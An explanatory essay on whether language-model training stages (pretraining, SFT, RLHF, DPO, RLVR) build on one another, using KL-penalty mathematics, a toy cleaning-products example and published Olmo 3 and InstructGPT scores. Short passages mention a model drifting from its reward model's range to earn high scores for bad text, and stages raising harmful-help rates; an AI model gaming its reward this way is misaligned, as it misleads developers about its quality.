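# Do the post-training stages of language models form a cumulative alignment process?

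## How does a text predictor become a chat assistant?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers turn the model into an assistant like ChatGPT by training it further in stages, with different data and objectives. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes three levels of training, in which the model learns first to predict words, then to follow instructions, and then to produce the continuations people prefer. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

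In the usual account, each post-training stage builds on the last and brings the model closer to what people expect of it. In a rival account, the stages yield separate products, built for different uses and judged by different standards. Deciding between these accounts requires knowing what each stage does to a model.

### One prompt, three models

*Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a January 2022 post by OpenAI, compares two models' responses to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3, which had no training beyond word prediction, responded with more prompts, starting with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and continuing with similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. This was a reasonable prediction, because on the web such a line could easily appear in a list of exercises. InstructGPT, a version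 of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on human demonstrations and rankings, replied that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back "so we could all see them."

A model that has seen demonstrations but no rankings falls between these two. In an invented example, it might reply, "On 20 July 1969, NASA's Apollo 11 mission landed two astronauts on the lunar surface." This answers the question correctly but doesn't suit a child. Training on rankings helps here because, among replies that all answer the question, it makes the ones people prefer more probable.

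### Pretraining and midtraining

Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage. The data are trillions of tokens of web pages, code, academic papers and the like, and the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) measures how badly the model predicted each token:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The actual next token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred. The formula treats helpful, false and vicious texts the same, except for how often they appear. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, called word prediction "very different than safely and effectively doing a task the user wants" in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022).

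Midtraining keeps this loss and changes the data. It is a short run at the end of pretraining, on selected or synthetic text with a lot of mathematics, code and question answering, and it may use a fiftieth as many tokens as pretraining or fewer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), describes adding instructions and written-out reasoning at this stage to prepare the model for later training. The result is a base model, which has been pretrained but has had none of the later training called post-training. A base model of 2025 may therefore have been trained on many instructions with their answers, so GPT-3 is an imperfect guide to how it behaves.

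### Supervised fine-tuning

Post-training usually opens with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Each example pairs a prompt $x$ with a response $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta$ is still the model's probability for the next token; the letter comes from reinforcement learning, where people call a model a policy. The loss is also unchanged. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, instruction tuning (SFT on instructions and their answers) still trains the model to predict the next token. But in the tuning text an answer always follows a request, so an explanation becomes the likely continuation of the moon-landing prompt.

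In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT using about 13,000 prompts for which hired contractors wrote example answers. Today's datasets contain millions of examples, and other language models write most of the responses. When the examples are dialogues, this training is part of conversational fine-tuning, which trains the model to act as a chat partner.

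Adding more examples does not fix one weakness of imitation, which is that the loss penalizes any departure from the demonstrator's wording, even one that improves the answer. OpenAI (2022), in the post that launched ChatGPT, described a subtler problem, that the ideal answer depends on what the model knows rather than what the demonstrator knows. A demonstrator who confidently states an obscure fact may teach the model to sound confident about facts it doesn't know.

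### Preference optimization: RLHF and DPO

People can often tell which of two answers is better even if they couldn't write either one. Preference optimization trains a model on these judgments. Its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two parts.

The developers first train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score $r(x,y)$. They fit it to comparisons in which people preferred a response $y_w$ to a response $y_l$:

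$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that people prefer one to the other. Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring response 88%. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts. Their labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

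Then the language model itself writes responses to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights towards higher scores. The target has a second term:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

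This second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It compares the model in training with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of an earlier checkpoint (a saved set of weights), here the one from the end of SFT. The divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses the model in training writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence is penalized.

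*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons to penalize a model for drifting from its starting point. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, so a model that drifts too far can get high scores for bad text. The penalty also keeps the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Jurafsky and Martin add that without the penalty, the model would typically forget what it learned in pretraining.

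The mathematics shows how closely this stage leans on the one before it. The best possible solution to the problem above is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The tuned model, in other words, is the reference model with its responses reweighted. Suppose the SFT model finds the "lunar surface" reply four times as likely as the child's version, and the reward model scores the child's version one point higher. With $\beta = 1$ the odds of the child's version rise by a factor of 2.7, and the adult reply still leads. With $\beta = 0.5$ they rise by a factor of 7.4, and the child's version wins by nearly two to one. A reply with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward. Actual training only approximates this optimum, so the formula describes what the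 method aims at and guarantees nothing about a particular model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same formula and drops the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for $r$ and put the result into the reward model's loss. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts one response's reward from the other's. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

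$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $h(y)$ measures how far the model in training has raised or lowered the log-probability of a response, compared with the reference model.

DPO training widens the gap in $h$ between preferred and rejected responses. It uses a fixed dataset of pairs, so the model does not have to generate responses during training. This makes DPO much simpler to run than RLHF. Recent open recipes commonly use it on a few hundred thousand pairs.

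### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open post-training recipe, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The method keeps the RLHF objective and replaces the reward model with an automatic check. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating problems for this kind of training, gives the objective in the same form as above, with a reward of one or zero:

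$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[v(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad v(x,y) \in \{0,1\}$$

The data are prompts, often around a hundred thousand, that come with an answer key, software tests or a list of checkable constraints. Nobody has to write example responses. In the most common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses to each prompt, and training compares each response's reward with the group's average. If two of eight responses are right (reward 1) and the rest are wrong (reward 0), the average is 0.25. The right ones then count as +0.75 and the wrong ones as −0.25, and training adjusts the weights to make the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A prompt on which all eight responses succeed, or all eight fail, provides no training signal.

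The signal is narrow. For the moon-landing prompt, a program can count the sentences in a reply but can't measure whether a six-year-old would understand them.

Developers differ on whether RLVR needs the KL penalty. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that reran the later stages of AI2's small OLMo 2 1B model, kept the penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. Ettinger and colleagues removed it from Olmo 3 so that training could change the model more freely, and saw neither over-optimization nor unstable training. Their algorithm still limits the size of each update, but it has no term that pulls the model back towards its starting checkpoint. One plausible reason this works is that an answer key, unlike a learned reward model, stays accurate however much the model changes. That explanation covers only part of their training, because they used another language model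 to judge open-ended chat.

### Three meanings of "what people expect"

Discussions of aligning a model with human expectations conflate at least three things. A model can follow instructions by doing the task in the prompt. It can give the responses people prefer when they compare several. And it can act on acceptable values, including honesty and safety, even when the user has asked for something else. These are easy to confuse because a single reply often satisfies all of them.

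The answer that follows an instruction most literally isn't always the one people prefer. OpenAI asked both InstructGPT and ChatGPT to tell about the time Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015. InstructGPT took the prompt literally and described how excited Columbus was to be there. ChatGPT first pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then played along. Most people would surely prefer ChatGPT's answer. But training on human preferences can also introduce faults. OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's wordiness partly on trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more comprehensive.

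Safety conflicts with instruction-following more directly, because refusing a harmful request means not following an instruction. OpenAI acknowledged in the InstructGPT post that training a model to follow instructions may make it easier to misuse.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and not to "human values" in general. Even within that group, labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Higher preference ratings are therefore evidence that raters prefer the model's responses, but inferring that the model has better values requires further argument.

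### Where the staircase came from

The stepwise view of post-training owes a great deal to three OpenAI releases in under three years. GPT-3 (2020) could do many tasks if the user worded the prompt cleverly. InstructGPT (January 2022) did them on request, and labelers strongly preferred its output. ChatGPT (late 2022) could hold a conversation, answer follow-up questions and challenge a false premise. Each release was easier to use than the last, and OpenAI adapted the numbered three-step diagram from the InstructGPT paper for ChatGPT. This made it natural to read the releases and the training steps as one progression, though the models' lineage is less direct. OpenAI called ChatGPT a "sibling" of InstructGPT and fine-tuned it from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, using new dialogues mixed with InstructGPT data recast as conversations. Human trainers wrote both sides of the new dialogues and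 later ranked alternative replies, so both SFT and RLHF included conversational training.

### A present-day pipeline

Unlike most developers, AI2 publishes its training data, so its late-2025 model family Olmo 3 is a good example of a recent training pipeline. The table covers the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Stage | Data | Amount | What training favours |
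|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic PDFs, code | 5.9 trillion tokens | Predicting the next token |
| Midtraining | Selected text, maths, code, instructions, reasoning | 100 billion tokens | The same |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with midtraining data | 50 billion tokens | The same, over longer texts |
| SFT | Prompts with reasoning and answers, mostly by other models | 2.3 million examples | Imitating the response |
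| DPO | Pairs of responses from a strong and a weak model | 200,000 pairs | Preferring the strong model's response |
| Reinforcement learning | Maths, code, constrained instructions, chat | 105,000 prompts | Passing a check or pleasing a judge model |

Some training stages have kept their names while their content has changed. The DPO stage, for example, uses no human comparisons. Ettinger and colleagues took the "preferred" response from Qwen3 32B, a capable model, and the "rejected" one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, reasoning that a clear difference in quality matters more than the quality of either response. They describe the stage as a way to improve reasoning. Earlier work had used preference tuning mainly to fit models to human values and preferences, whereas here it teaches the model to reason more like a stronger model.

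The proportions have held up better. Training the larger, 32-billion-parameter model took 56 days, with about 47 for base training and about nine for post-training. AI2 then ran the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on fewer processors to make an improved version.

The sequence also depends on the model being built. To make Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without writing out its reasoning, AI2 started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and applied a second round of SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. That path has four post-training stages, or seven stages counting from the start of pretraining.

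## What would make the training stages cumulative?

Almost every stage of the Olmo 3 pipeline starts from the previous stage's weights, as did the RLHF stage of InstructGPT. Neither side of the dispute denies this. But it does little to show that the stages are cumulative, because a later stage could overwrite what the earlier ones taught.

People who call the stages cumulative usually also mean that each stage repairs a fault left by the one before. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes SFT as teaching a model that continues text to follow instructions, and RLHF as dealing with the unhelpful, dishonest or unsafe answers that remain. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, describes a model that is "endowed with vast world knowledge and then refined to follow instructions." Whether this view is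 right depends on four separate claims.

### Four tests

*Gain* means that a model scores higher on alignment after a stage than before it. If $A$ is the alignment measure and $M_k$ is the model after stage $k$, this requires $A(M_k) > A(M_{k-1})$. The choice of $A$ matters a great deal because a stage can easily make a model more helpful but less safe.

*Persistence* means that what an earlier stage taught remains after later stages. Checking for it requires measurements both after the next stage and at the end of post-training, which is why *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) argues for measuring forgetting over the whole pipeline. A behavior can also persist simply because later stages barely affect it. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) give this kind of explanation in *Value Drifts* for why preference optimization rarely changed the values their models had picked up in SFT.

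*Dependence* means that a later stage works better because an earlier one came first. Rising scores along one training path can't show this. Showing it requires a comparison with a second model that skipped the earlier stage, or took the stages in another order, but was otherwise the same. A stage can easily raise a model's scores without making the next stage work better. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) warns that a high score after SFT can mislead developers about how good the model will be after reinforcement learning, and cites Meta's remark about Llama 4 that too much SFT may constrain the later stage. A stage might also lower a model's scores and still leave it easier to train.

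*Common aim* means that one standard of alignment is the right one for judging all the stages. Experiments alone can't settle whether there is such a standard, because that depends on what the models are for. A novelist who wants the next page of a villain's monologue may find the base model better than the chat model, and isn't obviously wrong. Without a common aim, a stage can still improve the model by that stage's own standard, but this is much less interesting because the stage trained the model towards that standard.

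### The two views, strong and weak

On the strong cumulative view, every post-training stage passes all four tests. Each stage makes the model better aligned by the same standard, preserves what earlier stages achieved, and prepares the model for the next stage. The view is false if any stage fails any of these tests.

According to the weak cumulative view, the stages taken together produce a model that is better aligned than the base model, by some standard that suits both, and that keeps most of what the earlier stages contributed. The view can be true even if individual stages make the model worse in some ways, and even if developers might have reached a similar model by running the stages in another order.

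The strong separate-products view is that the stages lack both persistence and a common aim: later stages mostly replace what earlier ones taught, and no single scale ranks a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a chat model from less to more aligned. Evidence that early lessons survive would count against the first claim but not the second.

On the weak separate-products view, the models share a lineage and much of their behavior, but each suits some uses better than the others do. Developers choose stages for the product they want to build, so a later checkpoint is better for some users and worse for others.

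Only the strong versions of these views contradict each other. A model could retain most of what it learns in training and end up a much better assistant, while some people still have good reason to prefer the base model. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how strong a claim each side means to make.

### When contributions simply add up

There is an idealized kind of training in which persistence is perfect, and one can prove it in a few lines. It is reward maximization under a KL penalty, carried all the way to its optimum. Take a single prompt, and let $p_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model, which is also the reference, gives the reply $y$. The stage has reward $r_1$ and penalty coefficient $\beta_1$. The proof in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) uses a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the new probabilities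 $p(y)$ summing to one, and sets the derivative of the penalized reward with respect to each $p(y)$ to zero:

$$r_1(y) - \beta_1\left(\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Since $\beta_1$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every reply, solving for $p(y)$ gives

$$p_1(y) \;\propto\; p_0(y)\,e^{\,r_1(y)/\beta_1}$$

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this reweighting formula, which is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered results that control theorists had published in the 2000s.

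Now let a second stage, with reward $r_2$ and coefficient $\beta_2$, take the result of the first as its reference model. Applying the formula again gives

$$p_2(y) \;\propto\; p_1(y)\,e^{\,r_2(y)/\beta_2} \;\propto\; p_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(y)}{\beta_1}+\frac{r_2(y)}{\beta_2}\right)$$

Each further stage adds a reward term to the exponent, and because a sum is the same in any order, the final model doesn't depend on the order of the stages. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as a prior, the exponentiated reward as evidence, and the tuned model as the posterior. Updating correctly on two pieces of evidence gives the same posterior whichever comes first.

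Whether the second stage retains what the first taught depends entirely on the choice of reference model. Suppose the second stage starts from the weights of the first but is penalized for straying from the original $p_0$. Its optimum is then $p_0(y)\,e^{r_2(y)/\beta_2}$, which doesn't include the first reward, even though training began from a model that had learned it. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) describes the same choice for repeated rounds of training. A fixed reference keeps the search near the initial model, while updating the reference each round lets the model move far from it over several rounds. In the usual recipe of SFT followed by DPO, the reference is the SFT model, so the optimum retains what SFT taught.

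The formula also shows that a path of several stages has the same optimum as one stage with a combined reward, $r_1/\beta_1 + r_2/\beta_2$. Halving $\beta_2$ therefore doubles the weight of the second reward relative to the first, even if no one intended that. Flaws in the rewards also add up. If both overrate long answers, the final model will be wordier than either stage alone would have made it. So each stage's effects can persist fully without the model getting closer to what people want.

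### An example with three replies

Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The model can refuse, help carefully by naming the combinations to avoid, or help harmfully by adding tips for producing a lot of gas. The base model gives these replies with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

A helpfulness stage multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 4 and 6, because its raters like thorough answers and don't think much about misuse. A safety stage multiplies them by 3, 2 and 0.1. (Each multiplier is $e^{r/\beta}$, so with $\beta = 1$ a factor of 4 corresponds to a reward of about 1.4.) Applying both gives 1.5, 2.4 and 0.12, which are divided by their total, 4.02, to get probabilities again.

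| Model | Refusal | Careful help | Harmful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After the helpfulness stage only | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| After the safety stage only | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| After both, in either order | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

The final model is clearly better than the base model, and both sets of multipliers still apply in full. But the helpfulness stage increases the rate of harmful help in either order, from 20% to 41% if it comes first and from about 1% to 3% if it comes second. A researcher who measured harmful replies before and after helpfulness training in the second case would report that it had eroded the safety training. That is correct about the model's behavior, but the safety stage's contribution is intact, since the rate would be 41% without it. Researchers testing for persistence therefore have to specify whether they are looking for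 the behavior or the contribution.

The order also changes which stage seems responsible for careful help. Safety training raises careful help from 41% to 60% when it comes second and lowers it slightly, from 30% to 28%, when it comes first. In both orders, it cuts the odds of careful help over refusal by a third, so the different percentages do not by themselves show that safety training depends on helpfulness training.

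So the ideal case passes the test of persistence but fails the test of dependence. The effects of the stages add up, but each stage would have its full effect without the earlier ones. People usually picture post-training as a process in which later stages build on earlier ones. The strong cumulative view requires that dependence, which this mathematics does not provide.

### Why imitation overwrites

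SFT has a different optimum. Korbak and colleagues point out that supervised training minimizes the divergence of the model from the distribution of its training data, $D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p)$. That divergence is zero only when $p = p_{\text{data}}$, and it does not depend on the starting model $p_0$. If SFT is carried to its limit, the model reproduces its training data on the prompts those data cover, whatever it did before.

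Suppose an SFT dataset answers the cleaning-products question with 10% refusals, 60% careful help and 30% harmful help. A model that has been through both of the earlier stages gives harmful help 3% of the time. SFT raises that to 30%, the same rate it produces in a model with no safety training. If SFT comes first and the safety stage second, the model ends up giving harmful help 2% of the time. The order of two KL-penalized stages doesn't matter when each takes the last checkpoint as its reference, but order matters a lot when one of the stages is imitation. This is one good reason to put SFT first, as most pipelines do. *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* (Niu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) notes an exception, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, whose developers alternated SFT and reinforcement learning twice.

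Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, show how stark the effect can be. They represent a model's outputs as a mixture of an old behavior, with share $w$, and a new one. In the simplest case, where the two behaviors never overlap, the loss from SFT on examples of the new behavior contains the term

$$\log\frac{1}{1-w}$$

which is smallest at $w = 0$. Training pushes the old behavior out completely, even if the model had a perfect copy of it, because the loss gives no credit for probability placed on outputs that never appear in the data. Mixing old examples into the data fixes this, and if they make up a tenth of the data, the old behavior keeps a tenth of the probability. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also prove that an objective of the KL-penalized kind retains the old behavior. This is less of a surprise than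 it sounds, since they define its target as a mixture that includes the old behavior. In a real pipeline, the reference model has to supply that part of the target.

KL-penalized stages should therefore retain the results of earlier training, while imitation should overwrite them if the imitated data comes from somewhere other than the model itself. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* that SFT can have exactly the same optimum as a KL-penalized stage if the developer samples responses from the reference model and weights each by $e^{r/\beta}$, scaled so that the weights for a prompt average one. SFT on these weighted samples then retains as much as the KL-penalized stage does.

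Reinforcement learning may preserve much of what earlier stages taught even without a KL penalty, which matters for models like Olmo 3, whose developers removed the penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor*, under simplifying assumptions, that when rewards are one or zero, training on the model's own samples leads to the always-successful model closest in KL divergence to the starting one. If the model could represent any distribution, this would be the starting model with its wrong answers removed and its right answers all made more likely by the same factor. So a model taught earlier to phrase three quarters of its right answers politely would still do so. On this account, whether the training responses come from the model or from outside matters more than whether developers call the stage SFT or RL.

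Niu and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same formula, that whichever stage comes second degrades what the first achieved. They prove that once SFT has matched its data exactly, a later KL-penalized stage can't lower the SFT loss and will generally raise it. They also prove, under further assumptions, that SFT after reinforcement learning lowers the reward. But both proofs start from a model that is already at the optimum of the first objective, so no later change could improve it on that objective. In the cleaning-products example, the safety stage raises the SFT loss from 0.90 to 1.49 while cutting harmful help from 30% to 2%. The higher loss is damage only if the demonstrations were the right standard. The theorems show that the stages have different objectives, which is a good reason to ask whether they share an aim, but they don't show that the second stage makes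 the model worse.

### Where real training departs from the ideal

Both halves of the prediction describe training run to convergence, and developers stop well before that. An SFT run that passes over its data a few times leaves some of the earlier behavior in place. For reinforcement learning, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that training approaches the Bayesian update only as it converges, and that in practice an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the model has drifted a set distance. Stopping early therefore makes the two kinds of stage less distinct. It can also make the order of stages matter where it shouldn't under the formula, because the result of an unfinished stage depends on the model it started from.

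A real model also departs from the formula because it uses one set of weights for all prompts and replies. The formula treats the probability of each reply to each prompt as separately adjustable, but in a real model, changing one probability changes others. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no setting of the weights that produces the ideal distribution. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, analyzed a simplified model with fixed internal features. They proved that for some datasets, DPO followed by SFT stays a fixed distance from the best compromise between the two objectives, however long each phase runs. Training on both objectives together closes the gap. The proof doesn't establish how common such datasets are.

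A KL penalty compares the model being trained with the reference model only on the prompts used in that stage. If the safety data contain no mathematics, the penalty can't measure changes in how the model does mathematics, and shared weights make such changes likely. Fernando and colleagues argue for this reason that the penalty can't prevent forgetting when the preference data differ from the SFT data. The prediction about imitation is also weaker for prompts that a stage's data don't cover. SFT on recipes, for example, doesn't directly train the model's answers to questions about cleaning products, so what an earlier stage taught about them may survive.

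The last departure from the ideal case is sampling, and it favors the staircase most. The formula gives a reply its full boost even if its probability is one in a million, but in reinforcement learning the model has to write a reply before the reward can reinforce it. Suppose a base model solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts, and training samples eight attempts per problem. The chance that at least one is correct is 0.8%, so nearly every problem yields no signal. If an SFT stage first raises the success rate to one in ten, the chance becomes 57%. The same reinforcement learning, with the same reward, then gets a signal from more than half of the problems, so what it can teach the model depends on the SFT stage before it.

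A good starting model doesn't guarantee that later training will succeed, however. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) constructed a case in which the starting model needs at most six attempts on average to produce the best reply. Basic policy-gradient training still drives the probability of that reply almost to zero, even as the average reward rises, because the probability shifts to replies that are merely decent. Recovery can then take exponentially many steps. A penalty for straying from the starting model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow substantial improvement is also too weak to stop the collapse. In their analysis, training succeeds with a strong penalty if the reference model is regularly reset to the latest checkpoint. Each round then makes a small, safe improvement, and a series of short rounds reaches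 a good model far sooner than one long run anchored to the starting model.

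## Does each stage leave the model better than the last?

The most direct evidence for a cumulative process would be scores that rise after every stage. Developers often publish scores for each stage, which show whether the model improved. Comparisons that test whether a stage depends on the earlier ones are rarer.

### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

InstructGPT was the first strong evidence for the stepwise account. Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training, and hired labelers compared each model's answers with those of the full-size SFT model. From worst to best, the results were plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a few worked examples placed before the prompt, the SFT model, and the models trained with reinforcement learning. A second group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

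Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When GPT-3's prompt included worked examples, the larger InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71%. In the formula that reward models use, an 85% win rate corresponds to a lead of 1.7 points and 71% to a lead of 0.9, so the worked examples closed about half the gap without any training.

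InstructGPT's gains on other measures were less even. On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful response, but it did not significantly improve on two tests of social bias.

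The size of the gain from instruction tuning also depends a lot on whose instructions are used. Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks phrased as instructions, using about a million examples of each. Labelers liked the resulting models slightly less than the SFT model, which was trained on about 13,000 prompts. One likely reason is that the public collections consist largely of classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

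Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some things GPT-3 did well. Scores fell on SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", meaning that the alignment procedure costs performance on tasks people may care about. The KL penalty towards the SFT model was already in place and did not prevent it. Their remedy was to add a third term to the RLHF objective:

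$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

The new term is the pretraining objective, computed on pretraining text and weighted by $\gamma$. Like mixing old examples into new data, it rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. It greatly reduced the performance losses, and labelers liked the resulting models about as much as those trained without it. But the smallest model trained this way scored slightly below GPT-3 of the same size on a test of truthfulness.

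Judged by labelers' preferences, each stage of InstructGPT's training improved the model. On several older benchmarks, the training doesn't produce that gain unless the developer takes precautions. The reinforcement learning started from an SFT model, so the results can't show how well it would have worked on GPT-3 directly, and they provide little evidence about whether it depends on SFT.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

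AI2 ran the same tests on Olmo 3 after each post-training stage. The table gives some of the scores that Ettinger and colleagues report for the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model.

| Test | What it measures | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solving competition problems | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| IFEval | Obeying constraints a program can check, such as a word limit | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
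| IFBench | The same, with constraints held back during development | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | How often a judge model prefers the answer to another model's, corrected for length | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| PopQA | Recalling facts, many of them obscure | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| Safety | Combined score on tests involving harmful requests | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

Some of these changes are too small to interpret. Ettinger and colleagues ran each test three times on 14 models and found that the standard deviation of a model's score was typically about 0.9 points on IFEval, 1.2 on AlpacaEval and 0.25 on MATH. Rerunning the test could therefore easily produce the changes on IFEval, but not plausibly the rise on MATH or the ten-point fall on AlpacaEval.

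The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, whose scores are averages of three runs, follows much the same pattern as the larger one. MATH rises at every stage (65.1 after SFT, 79.6 after DPO, 87.3 after reinforcement learning), while AlpacaEval peaks after DPO (21.8, 43.3, 40.9). Safety rises slightly after DPO, from 89.5 to 89.9, then falls to 87.6 after reinforcement learning. At both sizes, the final safety score is two or three points lower than after SFT, but the drop comes with DPO in the large model and with reinforcement learning in the small one, so it is hard to attribute it to either method in itself.

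Whether a stage improves a given score depends heavily on how high the previous stage left it. The 32-billion-parameter Think model scores 64.8 on safety after SFT, 65.3 after DPO and 68.8 after reinforcement learning. Its MATH score rises only from 95.6 to 96.1 over the same stages, because it was already close to the maximum.

Selection among training runs is another reason to expect average scores to rise, whatever the stages themselves tend to do. AI2 trained several versions at each stage, varying the learning rate and the amount of data, and used its test suite to help choose which version went forward. It would probably have rejected a DPO run that lowered the average in favor of one that didn't. Results depended considerably on the amount of data. Scores on AlpacaEval and a test of logic puzzles improved up to roughly 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs and then stalled or declined,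 while scores on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics contest, were still climbing. Rising averages therefore show that skilled developers can get an improvement from each stage, but they are weaker evidence that the stages inherently produce one.

### Do later stages work better because of earlier ones?

Ettinger and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Think model with all four combinations of DPO and RLVR, starting each from the same SFT checkpoint. RLVR here means 1,000 steps on the final reinforcement learning mix. The scores are averages over ten tests.

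| Starting point | Without RLVR | With RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

DPO alone adds 2.6 points and RLVR alone adds 1.8. Together they add 4.0, compared with the 4.4 expected if neither stage affected the other's contribution. Each figure comes from a single run, and the variation between repeat tests is enough to account for the 0.4 difference. On average, then, the gains are roughly additive, much as in the idealized case where each stage contributes a separate reward term.

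Ettinger and colleagues say that reinforcement learning (RLVR) improves a model more after DPO than directly after SFT. The model trained with both DPO and RLVR did score highest, which is a good reason to include both. But on average RLVR added slightly less after DPO (1.4 points) than without it (1.8), so these results don't show that DPO made RLVR more effective.

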